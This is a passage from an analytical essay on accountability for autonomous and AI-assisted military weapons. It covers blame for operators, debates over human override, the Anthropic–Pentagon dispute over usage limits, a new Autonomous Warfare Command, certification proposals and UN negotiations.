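Sparrow worries that it will be unfair to blame anyone, but Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that institutions will blame someone anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. But blaming the nearest person, she argues, protects the reputation of the machine and of the organisation behind it.

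One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who had little practice of doing it by hand at that height. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts concentrated on these. But the automation had contributed to their lack of practice, and it returned control to them at the worst moment.

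The same pattern appeared with Patriot, when senior officers blamed crews whom the Army itself had trained to trust the system. The Navy's judgment of Gettysburg's captain is a weaker example of it, because the captain had real authority to hold fire but lacked some of the information needed to make a good decision.

Elish's argument and Sparrow's can both apply to the same attack. If no one is clearly at fault, an organisation under pressure to name somebody is likely to choose the person at the controls. This is also a reason to distrust a policy that keeps a human in the loop mainly for accountability. An officer given 20 seconds per target can be blamed for an attack while the people who set that pace escape attention. It would be fairer to judge operators by what they could have known and done. To do that, investigators need a record of what the screen showed and how long the operator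 had, as well as of the machine's reasoning.

### Control by design or at the moment of firing

Two contributors to West Point's Modern War Institute disagree about where human judgment belongs. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct a targeting system. Ray Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader whose men wounded two of their own, argues that when soldiers fight at close range, a person must decide.

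Santoro gives the example of soldiers who know that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but have little else to go on. They have to judge a van by how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. Santoro disputes the usual view that this sort of judgment can't be turned into rules, arguing that if the clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, programmers can put them in a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition that fear and tiredness may have distorted.

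A force can attack a harmless van or fail to attack a dangerous one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should settle this balance in advance, because otherwise it will vary with whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual attacks.

Ramos objects that a model matches patterns without understanding them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to decide which. The enemy also tries to make those cues misleading. Ramos argues that more data and computing power won't solve this, because some of the limits are in what such systems can know.

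Ramos's own mistake supports Santoro's argument more than Ramos's. Every report that night supported the same conclusion, so a pause to reconsider would probably not have saved the two Rangers. Even if a machine only computes, tests are still needed to determine whether it shoots the wrong people more often than a frightened 25-year-old does.

However, Santoro assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, which is often false. It was true of the West Point cadets, but not of the Patriot officers who spared the second F/A-18 over Iraq. A soldier in the street may also know more than the system, for example from speaking to the van's driver that morning.

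It is also hard to notice when a system is going wrong. If a weapon's rate of wrong attacks rose from 1 to 2 percent, a monitor would need the results of roughly 900 attacks to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart, and by then about 18 attacks would have gone wrong. The monitor would also have to find out that those attacks were wrong, which took an outside investigation at Minab. A sudden failure would be much easier to spot, but the people watching for it would face the same long stretches of boredom as the Patriot crews.

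Santoro's approach gives a better account of responsibility. Military law already separates an honest mistake from negligence and from deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same scale to everyone involved. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more to blame than one who followed the proper tests, and a buyer who failed to check the evidence would be more to blame than one who checked it. This answers much of Sparrow's argument, as long as somebody records who knew what. Accountability also does not by itself require an officer to approve each attack, because the officer who sets the limits can answer for them, and the officials who judged the weapon fit for use can answer for that judgement.

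### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 one designer, Anthropic, tried to exercise this sort of responsibility by refusing certain uses in advance. The military had connected Anthropic's model Claude to Maven, but the company did not allow customers to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both restrictions. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm, including labelling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

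Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that autonomous weapons might prove essential to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

Pentagon officials said they had no wish to use AI for weapons without human involvement or for illegal surveillance, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. They also worried that a commander might lose a tool in the middle of a war if a company could decide which operations its software may support. NSPM-11 made this a general policy in June, requiring contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

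The Pentagon is right that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. A restriction by one supplier also lasts only until the military finds another, and the memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. Anthropic's clause therefore excluded something the government's rules allow. A maker that sells its product for a use in which it believes the product will fail would also be an obvious candidate for blame on Santoro's scale.

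Anthropic sued in March, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in a paper on military AI. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel supply-chain designation. Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, still described the dispute as a legal battle when they assessed the June memorandum, and wrote that most people saw the rule on ending contracts as a response to it. Whatever the courts decide about Anthropic, that rule leaves other suppliers little room to impose similar limits.

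### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to combine buying weapons with using them, so that soldiers and engineers can change designs quickly. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. The team's 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for nominating a commander by 7 January and starting initial operations by 1 October 2027. A command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

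The plan does not suggest that the Pentagon considers officers redundant. Each military department is creating specialties and career paths for people who work with robotic weapons, and the command will need a headquarters. The jobs will change, as more people prepare, limit and maintain autonomous systems.

Putting one commander in charge of both buying and using weapons could make it clearer who answers for a bad one. At present, the buyer can blame the unit for misusing the weapon, and the unit can blame the buyer for supplying a faulty one. But a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly is a poor judge of whether they are ready. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 provides an outside check, as long as the rewritten directive keeps it and waivers remain rare.

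### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an earlier check, in which companies would have to show that an AI system met standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before they could win a contract. A standard document would list the system's tests, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. The group argues that by the time a weapon is in service, its design has largely determined how well people can oversee it.

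This would give investigators the record they need to apply Santoro's scale of blame. A company that left a known fault off the document could not claim to have warned the buyer, and an officer who used the weapon outside its listed purposes could not blame the company. But the certificate would be less reliable the more the war differed from the tests. The group gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform worse in Germany or Russia.

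The group also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds is enough to stop an attack that is obviously wrong, but not to check a second source, which was needed to catch most of the errors in the cases above. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of Gettysburg each had about a minute. A minimum might do harm if officers treated five seconds as the normal time for a review.

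### The UN talks

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

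A non-binding text could still be useful if it specified what human control requires, since courts and military lawyers could refer to it when judging whether a commander had been careless. It would be much less useful if governments agreed on a phrase as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which each could read as permitting the weapons it already had. The drafting period runs until late 2028, about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating.
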